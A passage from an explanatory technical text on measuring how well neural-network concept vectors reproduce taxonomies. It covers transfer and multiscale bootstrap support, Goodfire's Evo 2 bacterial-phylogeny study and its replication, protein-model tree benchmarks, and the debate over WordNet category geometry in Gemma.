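0.999³⁵⁵⁹ ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent. Leaves from outside can also wander in. Some of the HIV sequences were especially likely to move because they were recombinants, mixtures of two subtypes with no single right place in the tree. In random subsets of 571 sequences, most of the subtypes had at least 70 percent support.

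The usual remedy is to remove the unstable leaves and start again. Lemoine and colleagues object that this is slow and statistically questionable. It also did little for their other large tree, of 1,449 mammals, where hundreds of species were slightly unstable. A standard program removed eight species from one version of that tree and three from another, but the number of branches with more than 70 percent support stayed the same.

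### The transfer bootstrap

Lemoine and colleagues instead give partial credit for a near match. For a branch b of the original tree, they look for the most similar branch in each rebuilt tree and count how many leaves would have to change sides to make the two identical. The average of this count over all the rebuilt trees is φ̄. If p is the number of leaves on the smaller side of b, the transfer support is

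TBE(b) = 1 − φ̄ / (p − 1)

TBE stands for transfer bootstrap expectation. The formula divides by p − 1 because that is the most moves a group of p leaves can need to match a branch in another tree. Every tree has a branch to each single leaf, and reducing a group of p leaves to one always takes p − 1 moves.

Consider a clade of 50 leaves in a tree of 200. If every rebuilt tree keeps 48 of them together and puts two elsewhere, ordinary support is 0. The transfer support is

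1 − 2/49 = 0.96

If half of the trees have the two strays and the other half have the complete clade, ordinary support is 50 percent and transfer support is 98 percent. Two strays matter much more in a clade of five, where a tree with two strays has a transfer support of 1 − 2/4, or 50 percent. For a pair of leaves, the two measures are always equal.

Subtype B has a transfer support of 99 percent, which means that on average about 36 of its 3,559 sequences were out of place. All the subtypes scored above 80 percent. Subtype B's ordinary support was only 3 percent. It was correct to reject the exact group, because the original clade also included two recombinants that did not belong there, but the 3 percent doesn't show how close the group was to being correct.

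The count also shows which leaves are unstable. In the mammal tree, the clade for monkeys and apes contained all 152 of those species, plus a rat and a jackal. The rat needed moving in 659 of the 1,000 rebuilt trees, but the jackal rarely did. The jackal's sequence was incomplete, and the available part was very similar to those of monkeys and apes, so it appeared in the same wrong place almost every time. Like ordinary support, transfer support can't detect an error that every resample repeats.

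Partial credit is less useful for small trees because small random trees get some too. *Distribution and asymptotic behavior of the phylogenetic transfer distance* proves that, without any real signal, transfer support approaches 0 as trees become very large. But with the eight invented creatures from Sobotka and colleagues' experiment, a planted group of four has an average transfer support of 28 percent by chance across all 315 balanced trees, compared with 3 percent for exact support. For a few dozen concepts, the chance level is worth working out with random trees of the same size.

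Transfer support is a good measure of whether a category broadly holds together. Kim and colleagues' Pacific group, with about a dozen languages, had 57 percent ordinary support. If each of the trees that lacked the exact group misplaced only one language, transfer support would be about 96 percent, and it would be fair to call the group robust. If the group dissolved completely in those trees, transfer support would stay at 57 percent. For checking whether one particular concept belongs to a category, the share of trees that place that concept with the rest is more direct, because a category can score 96 percent even when the same two concepts are misplaced in every tree.

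### Support as a probability

Suppose a clade has 70 percent support. This could mean that a new sample of the same size would have a 70 percent chance of producing the clade, which biologists call repeatability. It could mean that the clade has a 70 percent chance of being real, which is accuracy. Or it could be a confidence level, in which case a clade that isn't real would get this much support at most 30 percent of the time.

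Hillis and Bull (1993), in *An Empirical-Test of Bootstrapping as a Method for Assessing Confidence*, tested support values as measures of repeatability and accuracy, using computer simulations and laboratory-bred organisms with a known family tree. As an estimate of repeatability, support was right on average but so imprecise that they called it "virtually useless" unless the clade was almost certain to reappear.

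In the example with species X, Y and Z, if Y and Z were equally close to X, a new sample would pair X with Z half of the time. But the support calculated from any one sample would be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 percent. If the true repeatability were 84 percent, 95 percent of samples would give support between 17 and 99.8 percent. By the same approximation, the chance that new recordings would reproduce the Pacific group could be anywhere from 4 to 98 percent. The three-point margin from using 1,000 trees doesn't include this uncertainty.

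Support usually underestimated accuracy. Clades with at least 70 percent support usually had at least a 95 percent chance of being real. But this held only when all lineages changed at similar rates, the tree was symmetric, and no more than 20 percent of characters changed along each internal branch. When rates were very unequal, or so many characters changed that the signal was almost lost, support above 50 percent overstated accuracy.

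Many biologists adopted 70 percent as a general threshold without those conditions. Rokas and colleagues used it to define strong support when they reported widespread conflict between the yeast genes. Taylor and Piel (2004), in *An Assessment of Accuracy, Error, and Conflict with Support Values*, then checked the single-gene trees against a reference tree built from all 106 genes. Clades with 70 percent support appeared in the reference tree only about 70 percent of the time. The yeast data don't meet two of Hillis and Bull's conditions, because the tree is asymmetric and the species evolved at unequal rates. With a threshold of 95 percent, between 97.4 and 100 percent of the clades were correct, and at most three of the 106 gene trees strongly contradicted the reference tree. Much of the apparent conflict between genes could therefore have been due to chance.

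### A test with average linkage

These studies used evolutionary models and methods that are rare in work on neural networks. In *Generation of hierarchically correlated multivariate symbolic sequences*, Tumminello, Lillo and Mantegna (2008) ran a similar test with average linkage and no model of evolution. They started with a known tree of nine leaves and generated a sequence of symbols for each leaf. For each position, their program draws a symbol at the root and, with a set probability, gives it to every leaf. Otherwise it moves down to the next branching points and draws new symbols there. Leaves that separate lower in the tree share more symbols, much as the invented creatures in the same pair shared more properties.

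The researchers generated 1,000 datasets for each setting, built a tree from each, and resampled each dataset 100 times. Clades with more than 80 percent support were usually correct more than 95 percent of the time. With sequences of 150 symbols, 70 percent support was enough for that accuracy. The rule failed when the sequences had only 30 symbols and the similarity between leaves rose by just 0.05 from one branching point to the next. With 2,000 symbols and the same 0.05 step, 6,984 of the 7,000 clades had more than 90 percent support, and all of those were correct.

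The data in these simulations met every requirement of the method. They came from a tree, each position was independent, and the dissimilarity measure matched the way the program produced mismatches, so there was no bias that the support values could fail to detect. None of this is guaranteed for a network's concepts, so an 80 percent threshold is only a starting point. A better guide would be to generate artificial vectors from a known tree, with the same amount of noise and number of prompts as the network's data, and count how often clades at each level of support are correct.

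### The multiscale bootstrap

Statisticians disagreed about why Hillis and Bull's support values were too low. According to *Weighted bootstrapping*, Felsenstein and Kishino replied that the low values come from summarizing the evidence for a clade with a p-value, not from the bootstrap itself. Efron, Halloran and Holmes (1996), in *Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees*, concluded that ordinary support is a reasonable first approximation to a confidence level but can err in either direction.

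They explain this geometrically, treating every possible dataset as a point in a space. In one region of the space, the method returns a tree with a given clade. The resampled datasets form a cloud around the observed one, and the support is the share of the cloud inside the region. If the region's boundary is flat, this share equals the confidence level. If the boundary curves around the region, more of the cloud falls outside and the support is too low. If it curves the other way, the support is too high.

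The multiscale bootstrap estimates this curvature by changing the size of the cloud. Resampled datasets with fewer columns than the original scatter more widely, and larger ones scatter less. Suzuki and Shimodaira's pvclust uses ten sizes by default, from 0.5 to 1.4 times the original. If r is the relative size, the expected support is

support(r) = Φ(a√r − c/√r)

where a measures how far the observed data lie inside the region and c measures the curvature of its boundary. Pvclust finds the values of a and c that best fit the support at all ten sizes, and then reports

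AU = Φ(a + c)

AU stands for "approximately unbiased". The table compares two made-up clades that have the same ordinary support.

| | Half size | Full size | 1.4 times | AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary (a = 0.8, c = 0) | 71% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Curved boundary (a = 1.2, c = 0.4) | 61% | 79% | 86% | 95% |

An ordinary bootstrap would treat these clades alike. Support for the clade with the curved boundary rises faster as the samples grow, which shows that 79 percent is too low for that clade.

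The word "unbiased" refers only to this geometric error. Both of the conflicting yeast trees had 100 percent support on every branch, so the multiscale bootstrap has nothing to correct in them. Pvclust also resamples a vector's dimensions, not the prompts that produced it. To apply the method to prompts, a researcher would have to vary the number of prompts drawn for each concept and fit the same curve to the resulting support values.

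## Bacterial species inside Evo 2: how the choice of distance changes the result

The yeast genes gave two conflicting trees because base composition distorted one method's distances between species. The same problem can arise in a network that reads DNA. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, reports in *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) that the DNA model's internal vectors for bacteria reflect how the species are related. It used three measures of distance between the same vectors, and their correlations with evolutionary distance ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. A small replication got correlations of only 0.105 to 0.504.

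### Vectors for 2,400 species

Evo 2 works like a chatbot's language model, but its tokens are the letters of DNA. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes training it to predict the next letter in genomes from all domains of life. Identifying the species a sequence comes from helps it predict the rest of that sequence.

Goodfire chose more than 2,400 bacterial species from the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), which provides a classification of microbes and an evolutionary tree with branch lengths. The reference distance between two species is the length of the path between them on that tree. It reflects the number of mutations that separate them in 120 genes.

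Two closely related bacteria have nearly identical copies of many genes. If the model processed the same gene from both, their activations would be similar even if it had learned nothing about species. Goodfire's researchers therefore randomly sampled 4,000-letter regions from each genome, covering about 5 percent of it. They ran each region through the model and kept the activations from layer 24 of 32 for the last 2,000 letters, so that the model had at least 2,000 letters of context for each. They averaged these activations to get one vector per species. They chose layer 24 because simple classifiers identified a species' taxonomic group best from that layer.

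### Cosine distance and paths through a graph

Goodfire first compared cosine similarity with the reference distance. Similarity mostly fell as evolutionary distance grew, but the relationship was not a straight line. One reason this can happen is that cosine distance stops growing once two vectors have nothing in common. Take four made-up species:

- A = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- B = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- C = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0)
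- D = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1)

In a chain of four species, A, B, C and D, each species shares one feature with the next. The angle between neighbors is 60 degrees, but A is at 90 degrees to both C and D, so cosine distance from A can't show that D is farther along the chain than C.

Adding up the short steps solves this. If only neighbors are linked, the path from A to C is 120 degrees long and the path from A to D is 180. For real data, an analyst links each vector to its K nearest neighbors and defines the distance between any two vectors as

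d_G(i, j) = the smallest total length of any path of links from i to j

The method comes from Isomap, an older technique that *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026) applies to gene activity using Euclidean distances. Goodfire measured the length of each link as an angle instead.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to trust such paths. Suppose the cosine similarity of two vectors is some smooth function g of the squared distance d² between the things they stand for. For vectors of length 1 that are close together, the straight-line gap is then approximately

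‖x − y‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d

where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Every short step is thus proportional to the true distance, with the same constant everywhere, and so is a path made of many short steps. The result depends on that assumption about g, and on having enough vectors to keep the steps short.

If K is too small, the graph splits into disconnected pieces, and if it is too large, the graph gains shortcuts between distant groups. Goodfire used the smallest K that connected all the species, which was 27. The graph was still disconnected at K = 26, so there must have been a group of at least 27 species whose members' 26 nearest neighbors were all within the group. Goodfire doesn't identify this group, but the largest reference distances, where the trend stopped being linear, almost always involved the order Mycoplasmatales. These bacteria have no cell walls and very small genomes, and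 Goodfire suspects that the graph doesn't capture them well.

Graph paths don't always help much. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn* (2026) tested them on a model of gene activity in single cells, using distances between genes to pick out pairs in which one gene regulates the other. The score was the chance that a true pair is closer than a false one. Graph paths raised it by only 0.013 over Euclidean distance, and the improvement was significant in seven of 12 layers.

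### Distance in a learned subspace

For its third measure, Goodfire trained a new distance on the reference tree itself. A table of weights W reduces each species vector x to ten numbers, and the angle between two of these shorter vectors gives the predicted evolutionary distance:

z = W(x − b), d̂ = β × angle(z₁, z₂)

Here b is a fixed offset and β converts angles into evolutionary distance. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

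(d̂ − d)² + α‖x̂ − x‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted distance. In the second term, x̂ is the best reconstruction of the original vector from its ten numbers, so this term favors dimensions that account for much of the variation between species. The number α sets the weight of the second term.

The predicted distances correlated with the reference at 0.98, and the ten dimensions captured about 70 percent of the variance in the vectors. Goodfire also repeated the training with 20 percent of the species held out. It held out whole clades, about 20 of them with roughly 24 species each, because a species held out on its own would usually have close relatives in the training set, making it easy to place. The correlation on the held-out clades was about 0.9.

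### A replication with weaker correlations

In *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), Jacob Green and Jake Yukich repeated Goodfire's study with 2,458 species, trying to follow its procedure wherever it was published. They did this in four and a half days on one graphics processor, as part of a training program in AI safety research. The table compares their correlations with Goodfire's. A linear correlation is 1 if the points fall on a rising straight line, and a rank correlation is 1 if both distances put all the pairs of species in the same order.

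| Distance between vectors | Type of correlation | Goodfire | Green and Yukich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Rank | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Graph paths | Linear | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Learned subspace, training species | Linear | 0.98 | 0.504 |
| Learned subspace, held-out clades | Linear | About 0.9 | Not measured |

The first row uses a different type of correlation, so these figures don't show whether graph paths improved on cosine distance in either study. The large differences are between the two studies, and between the learned subspace and the other measures.

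Green and Yukich think their scores were lower mainly because of the choice of species. They took their species from three files of Evo 2's training data, which may overrepresent some well-studied groups. Goodfire didn't publish how it selected its species, but its selection may have covered the tree more evenly. Green and Yukich also used Goodfire's K of 27, which may not have suited their species. An earlier run with fewer species gave a cleaner plot.

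A simple model shows how much the choice of species could explain. Suppose the network's distances are proportional to the reference distances, plus random error. If the proportional part has a standard deviation of s and the error has a standard deviation of e, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

A correlation of 0.78 requires s to be 1.25 times e, and a correlation of 0.379 requires s to be 0.41 times e. If the errors were equal, the reference distances in Goodfire's sample would have to be about three times as spread out. The same calculation for the learned subspace gives a factor of more than eight, which is hard to believe. An uneven sample could also increase the error, for instance by making the graph worse, but the learned subspace doesn't use the graph.

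The two studies may also have sampled DNA differently. Green and Yukich describe their sampling both as about 5 percent of each genome and as five samples per genome. In a genome of four million letters, 5 percent is 50 regions of 4,000 letters, while five regions cover only 0.5 percent. If they used five, their species vectors were much noisier than Goodfire's, which would lower all three correlations.

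Goodfire reports a correlation of 0.98 on the species used in training and about 0.9 on held-out clades. The paper's 0.504 also comes from species used in training, so it measures the same thing as Goodfire's 0.98. One of the paper's explanations for the gap, that the 0.98 comes from held-out clades, is therefore mistaken, and the gap still needs an explanation.

Green and Yukich's training procedure may explain part of the gap. The version of Evo 2 they used has 4,096 numbers in each vector, more than the number of species, so a table of weights can normally send the training species to almost any positions in ten dimensions. The reconstruction term could have prevented this, but they report that it had almost no effect. A score of 0.504 on the training species therefore suggests that training stopped at a poor solution, although it had appeared to converge. Running both procedures on the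 same published list of species would show how much of the gap comes from the data and how much from the code.

### Reading out a taxonomy

The same freedom makes Goodfire's 0.98 less informative than it looks, because even random vectors with 4,096 numbers each could be fitted to the evolutionary distances of 2,400 species. Two other results are better evidence. The subspace holds about 70 percent of the variance, whereas ten dimensions of random vectors would hold less than 2 percent, and it still works on held-out clades.

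The score of 0.9 on held-out clades shows that the species vectors contain information about ancestry that a linear map can extract. It doesn't show that the model organizes its vectors by ancestry, because the reference distances determined which directions to keep and how to weight them. Similarly, someone who knew the country of origin of a few hundred recipes in a cookbook could learn to predict the origin of the rest from their spices, even if the book were sorted by main ingredient.

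Cosine distance and graph paths are better evidence about how the vectors are organized, because neither uses the reference tree. Green and Yukich also found the weakest correlations using these measures. Ancestry is a major part of how the vectors are arranged if a correlation of 0.80 is typical of cosine distance, but a minor part that training can amplify if 0.105 is typical.

A tree built from the learned subspace would have the same weakness, because its branching would partly copy the reference taxonomy. Good agreement between the two could therefore be a false pass, so an auditor should score the tree only on clades left out of training. The auditor can also shuffle the species names on the reference tree, train a new subspace and test how well it predicts distances for held-out species. A score clearly above zero would mean the procedure is flawed.

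"Held out" here means only that Goodfire withheld the clades from the subspace. Evo 2 had probably seen many of these species, because its training data include the GTDB's representative genomes. During the later part of training, Brixi and colleagues also inserted labels into the GTDB sequences every 131,000 letters, each giving the species' full lineage from domain down to species. The model didn't have to predict the labels, but it could use them to predict the DNA that followed. Evo 2 could therefore have learned some of the taxonomy from labels that come from the same database as the reference tree.

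Whether Evo 2 uses the subspace is also an open question. Goodfire reports no test of whether moving a species' vector within the subspace changes the model's predictions. Such a test is needed because a network can encode evolutionary distance without reliably using it. MSA Pairformer, a different network, predicts which parts of a protein touch each other by comparing related proteins and weighting each one. Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don't reliably exploit it* (2026) found that these weights follow evolutionary distance, quite closely in some layers, but that giving every protein the same weight often produced better predictions.

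### What nucleotide statistics can explain

Taking DNA from random places avoids comparing the same gene in two species, but it leaves differences that run through the whole genome, as critics of the study noted in an online discussion. For example, G and C make up less than 30 percent of the DNA in some bacteria and more than 70 percent in others.

Averaging preserves exactly this kind of information. Imagine a network whose activations record only the current letter, with one fixed vector for each of the four. The average over a long sequence is then

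p_A v_A + p_C v_C + p_G v_G + p_T v_T

where p_A is the share of the letter A and v_A is its vector. Everything about the order of the letters has gone, and only the base composition is left. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) describes this happening in a network for building evolutionary trees. Early in training, averages over more than 1,000 positions were almost identical for every species, because the species had nearly the same composition. The researchers replaced the average with a measure of how similar two sequences are position by position. Among bacteria, whose composition varies widely, the plain average would separate the species, and a simple letter counter could look as if it understood ancestry.

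Evo 2's activations record more than single letters, so Goodfire tested how often each combination of one to four letters occurs in a genome, which gives 340 frequencies (4 + 16 + 64 + 256). A standard prediction program could use these frequencies to estimate a species' position in the learned subspace with a correlation of about 0.9. Squaring that figure suggests that the frequencies account for about 80 percent of the variation.

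Goodfire interprets this as a clue to how the model recognizes species. It compares the statistics to an author's writing style, which a language model can pick up from a page of text. Related bacteria tend to have similar statistics, so a model that tracks these statistics will also track ancestry to some extent. But composition can group species that aren't closely related, as it did with the yeasts. Goodfire's results are compatible with a model that represents ancestry and with one that represents only the DNA's statistics.

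The missing comparison is a baseline made from the 340 frequencies alone. An analyst could calculate cosine distances, graph paths and a learned subspace from them just as from Evo 2's vectors. If the baseline matched the reference tree equally well, the network would have added nothing to the result. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) found that the frequencies of short letter combinations competed well with the vectors of DNA models across 57 DNA classification tasks. Adding a model's vectors to the frequencies improved predictions substantially for NTv3 and less for Caduceus. The same test on Evo 2 would show whether its vectors contain information about ancestry beyond composition.

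### Why correlated distances can hide wrong branches

Goodfire's critics also objected that correlation is the wrong measure. Biologists use an evolutionary tree for its branching and branch lengths, and a single correlation between distances summarizes both poorly. The critics proposed building a tree from the vectors and comparing it with the reference tree.

An example with eight species shows how far apart the two kinds of score can be. The reference tree is ((AB)(CD))((EF)(GH)). Its distances are 0.4 within a pair, 0.5 between the two pairs in a group of four, and 2.0 between the groups of four. Suppose one network has the same distances but confuses B with C and F with G. A second network makes no such mistakes but has distances of 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in place of 0.4, 0.5 and 2.0. Average linkage gives these results:

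| | Correlation with reference distances | Reference clades recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.998 | 2 of 6 |
| Second network | 0.62 | 6 of 6 |

The first network has an almost perfect correlation even though it gets every pair wrong, while the second has a much lower correlation and a tree that is exactly right.

For any four leaves, the branching depends on small differences between sums of distances. An analyst can add up the distances in three ways:

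d(A, B) + d(C, D), d(A, C) + d(B, D), d(A, D) + d(B, C)

The smallest sum shows which leaves pair up. In the reference, the first sum is 0.8 and the other two are 1.0, so A pairs with B. In the first network, the second sum is the smallest, so A pairs with C. The 0.2 difference between sums determines the branching, but it hardly affects a correlation calculated over distances of up to 2.0.

The effect can be larger with thousands of species. If 2,400 species formed 240 genera of ten, only 10,800 of their 2.88 million pairs, or 0.4 percent, would be in the same genus. A network could scramble the species within every genus with almost no change in the correlation. A score of 0.98 therefore can't show whether Evo 2's vectors reproduce the finer branches of the bacterial tree.

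The test the critics asked for is practical. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) applied it to networks that model protein sequences, using sequences from simulated evolution so that the true tree was known. It built neighbor-joining trees from the networks' vectors and compared their branching with the true tree's using several tree distances, including the clustering information distance. For Evo 2, the GTDB tree could stand in for the true tree. Comparing trees built from cosine distances and from graph paths would show whether the choice of distance changes the branching as well as the correlation, and scores within each phylum would show how well the finer branches match GTDB.

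### Trees from protein models

*Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benchmark that scores networks by their trees. It tests seven protein models and Evo 2 on reference trees from two collections. TreeBase supplied 1,533 trees from published studies, averaging 53 sequences each, and TreeFam supplied 9,586 trees of animal gene families, averaging 33. For each reference tree, the benchmark uses neighbor joining to build a tree from the Euclidean distances between the network's vectors for the sequences, then measures the normalized Robinson-Foulds distance between the two trees.

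They compared the networks with two methods that use no neural network. The simpler one is Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences differ. The other is a standard pipeline in which MAFFT lines up matching parts of the sequences and FastTree builds the tree. They also trained their own network, Phyla, to get the branching right. These are some of the scores, and lower is better.

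| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
| MAFFT and FastTree | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Phyla | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ESM2, 650 million weights | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ProGen2-Large | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion weights | 0.84 | 0.84 |

If both trees are binary, a score of 0.84 means they share 16 percent of their splits. A TreeFam tree of average size has 30 splits, so about five would be shared, compared with about 20 for the standard pipeline. None of the eight existing models beat simple Hamming distance on TreeBase, but six did on TreeFam, so the networks' vectors contain some useful information about branching.

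Evo 2's low scores don't directly test Goodfire's result, because the benchmark uses proteins, while Evo 2 learned from DNA, and each tree compares versions of a gene or protein instead of averages over whole genomes. Robinson-Foulds distance also penalizes a single misplaced leaf heavily. Even the standard pipeline scores only 0.65 on TreeBase, so part of the distance there may come from the reference trees or from sequences with too little information.

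Another part of the benchmark is closer to Goodfire's study. Ektefaie and colleagues took 500 organisms from the GTDB, in 50 groups of ten, and averaged each organism's vectors over 120 proteins. They then sorted the organisms into 50 clusters and measured homogeneity, which is 1 if no cluster mixes organisms from different groups. Over five random samples, Evo 2 averaged 0.82 when the groups were species and 0.58 when they were classes, a much broader category. Random clusters of equal size would score about 0.44, so the result for classes is only modestly better than chance. Evo 2 scored lower on the sample in the paper's main results, with 0.64 for species and 0.50 for classes.

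The other networks may lack Phyla's kind of training. Phyla reads all the sequences for a tree together, and it learns by comparing the three sums of distances for sets of four sequences and making the correct sum the smallest. When the researchers trained the same network to fill in missing letters instead, its score on TreeFam worsened from 0.58 to 0.79. They also added a small network to ESM2 and trained only that addition on the same sums. ESM2's score hardly changed on TreeBase and worsened from 0.67 to 0.79 on TreeFam. Training a new distance on top of existing vectors, as Goodfire did, therefore doesn't guarantee better branching on new trees.

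The benchmark tested only Euclidean distance with the original vectors, so its results don't support the title's broader claim about other distances. Cosine distance or graph paths might recover more of the branching from the same networks. If the researchers kept the vectors, they could test this without rerunning the models.

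## WordNet categories inside language models: tests against random concepts

Goodfire got its highest correlation by training a new distance on the reference tree. Whitening also changes the distances between vectors, but it uses no taxonomy and only rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported that after whitening, a model's vector for a WordNet category is at right angles to the differences among its subcategories' vectors. For example, the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal". Critics then found the same pattern in lists of random words. Their dispute helps show which null models an audit needs. A null model is a comparison with no real taxonomy present, so its score measures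 what chance and the method can produce on their own.

### Why the model's output doesn't fix the angles

In its last step, a language model compares a vector ℓ for the text so far with a fixed vector γ(y) for every token y. The probability of each token is proportional to

exp(ℓ · γ(y))

An analyst can subtract the same vector from every token vector, multiply the results by an invertible matrix, and apply the matching inverse to the text vectors without changing any of the model's probabilities. But the angles and distances between tokens can change. The model's output therefore doesn't determine whether two concepts are at right angles, and the analyst has to choose a scale before measuring the angle.

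Park and colleagues choose it by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if a writer can vary either one freely, as with the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. A causal inner product is a way of computing dot products that puts the vectors for any two such concepts at right angles. They estimate it by whitening all the model's token vectors:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − m)

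Here m is the mean token vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together.

### The argument for right angles

The theory treats a concept as a set of tokens. The set for "mammal" includes "dog" and "cats", which also belong to the set for "animal". A concept is subordinate to another if all its tokens belong to the other's set.

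The vector for "animal" has to meet two conditions. Adding it to the text vector must make animal tokens more likely, and it must not change the relative probabilities within any subordinate or causally separable concept. Adding a vector v multiplies the odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by

exp(v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)))

If "cat" had a larger dot product with the animal vector than "dog" did, adding the vector would make "cat" more likely relative to "dog". Every animal token must therefore have the same dot product with the vector. All other tokens must share a different value, which Park and colleagues set to zero by their choice of origin.

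The right angles follow from the same reasoning. The difference between the bird and mammal vectors moves probability from mammals to birds. Adding the animal vector must not do this, so under the causal inner product

v_animal · (v_bird − v_mammal) = 0

The bird vector is the animal vector plus an extra part, v_bird − v_animal, which is at right angles to the animal vector.

This geometry would suit a clustering algorithm well. Suppose the extra parts at different branching points are also at right angles to each other, which goes somewhat beyond what the theorem proves. By Pythagoras, the squared Euclidean distance between two concepts is the sum of the squared lengths of the extra parts along the path between them. If "animal" and "plant" each add 3 to the squared distance, and "bird", "fish", "tree" and "flower" each add 1, the squared distance from bird to fish is 2 and from bird to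 tree is 8. Average linkage would recover this taxonomy exactly.

The theorem applies only if such vectors exist. Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce perfect ones, so whether a real model comes close has to be tested.

### Tests on WordNet categories

The tests used Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and represents each one with 2,048 numbers. They covered the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that have at least 50 words in that vocabulary. A form of linear discriminant analysis estimated each category's vector by looking for a direction in which the category's words have a high average projection and little spread. Tests on LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

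The strongest evidence comes from held-out words. Park and colleagues fitted a vector to 70 percent of each category's words and projected the other 30 percent onto it, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also averaged about 0, so the fitting procedure alone can't produce the result.

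A steering test is less convincing. Adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average. The theory predicts that this should not change the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words for any pair. The average change was only −0.06, but its standard deviation across word pairs was 1.22, so the odds for a typical pair rose or fell by a factor of about three. The researchers also tested the vectors on the same words they had used to fit them.

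To test for right angles, they measured the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. The cosine was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, but it was also close to 0 after they shuffled the token vectors, even though shuffling destroyed the meaning of every category.

### Why a made-up hierarchy passes

A child category shares all its words with its parent, and this alone produces the right angle. Suppose a parent has N words whose vectors are random, at right angles to each other, and of squared length d. Its child has n of these words, and the mean of its words' vectors represents each category. Then

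child · parent = n × d / (n × N) = d / N

parent · parent = N × d / N² = d / N

so parent · (child − parent) = 0. In an appendix, Park and colleagues give this argument for a child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" inside a parent that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

To remove the effect, they drew a separate 70 percent of the words for each category, so that a child's sample no longer fell entirely within its parent's. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, but the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. The same calculation predicts this shift, because with separate samples child · parent is still d/N on average, but parent · parent rises to d/(0.7N). The cosine becomes −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.19 for one with a third. Real categories are less sensitive to the sampling because the words left out resemble those kept.

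Park and colleagues also replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, which moved the cosines far from 0. They take this as evidence that the right angles aren't just a product of high-dimensional space. But if two vectors r and c are at right angles and equally long, the cosine between r and c − r is

−1 / √2 ≈ −0.71

because subtracting r builds in a component that points away from r. Meaningless vectors would give the same result, so this baseline can't distinguish a real taxonomy from a made-up one. Shuffled vectors with separate samples can.

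### Random words and untrained vectors

Park and colleagues added their shuffled baselines after critics challenged the first version of their paper. The original critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, ran Park's code on two new sets of words. One set had five categories, each with about 100 unrelated things such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The plots for these categories looked much like the published plots for animals. A later version of the critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, found the same geometry in untrained token vectors.

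The critics attribute this to the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.022, so nearly all pairs of random vectors are close to perpendicular.

A second problem is that Park and colleagues plotted the same words they used to fit the animal vectors. With 100 words and 2,048 dimensions, there is nearly always a direction in which all 100 have the same projection, whatever the words mean, so even a nonsense category will look tidy. The held-out test avoids this problem by using words left out of the fit, and shuffled categories fail it.

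The critics raised a similar objection about shapes. Park and colleagues represent a set of categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, as a shape with one corner for each category. But any three points that aren't in a line form a triangle, and four points nearly always form a tetrahedron, so we learn little from finding such a shape. We learn more from how far the corners are from the center and how tightly the words cluster around them. One reader of the original critique repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary. These sets also formed shapes, but their corners were closer to the center than those of the animal categories.

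Golechha and colleagues conclude that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". That is fair for the shapes and for the right angles when the samples overlap fully, but it is too strong for the test on held-out words, which random vectors in the same 2,048 dimensions fail.

### Joy and sadness

The critics' other set of words covered joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. They expected words for joy to project negatively onto the sadness vector, since the two emotions are opposites, but the projections clustered around zero. They argued that a transformation putting opposites at right angles is a poor basis for steering a model toward one emotion and away from another.

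Park replied that the critics had plotted joy words without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' word lists, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random vectors. The cosine between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so they were not at right angles. A category and a difference are supposed to be at right angles only when the category is a parent, and sadness is not a parent of joy.

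A positive cosine between joy and sadness makes sense in a taxonomy, because both are emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found a negative cosine, but they had subtracted the mean over all the emotions, which removes what emotions have in common. Park had subtracted the mean over the whole vocabulary. The studies also used different models and layers, but the choice of mean alone can change the sign. If an audit mixes emotions with other concepts, subtracting the emotions' mean from only the emotion vectors would erase part of what makes them a clade.

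### When whitening erases the tree

Whitening can do much more damage in a small audit. If an auditor whitens k concept vectors, each with at least k − 1 dimensions, using their own covariance, every pair of concepts ends up the same distance apart, whatever the vectors were.

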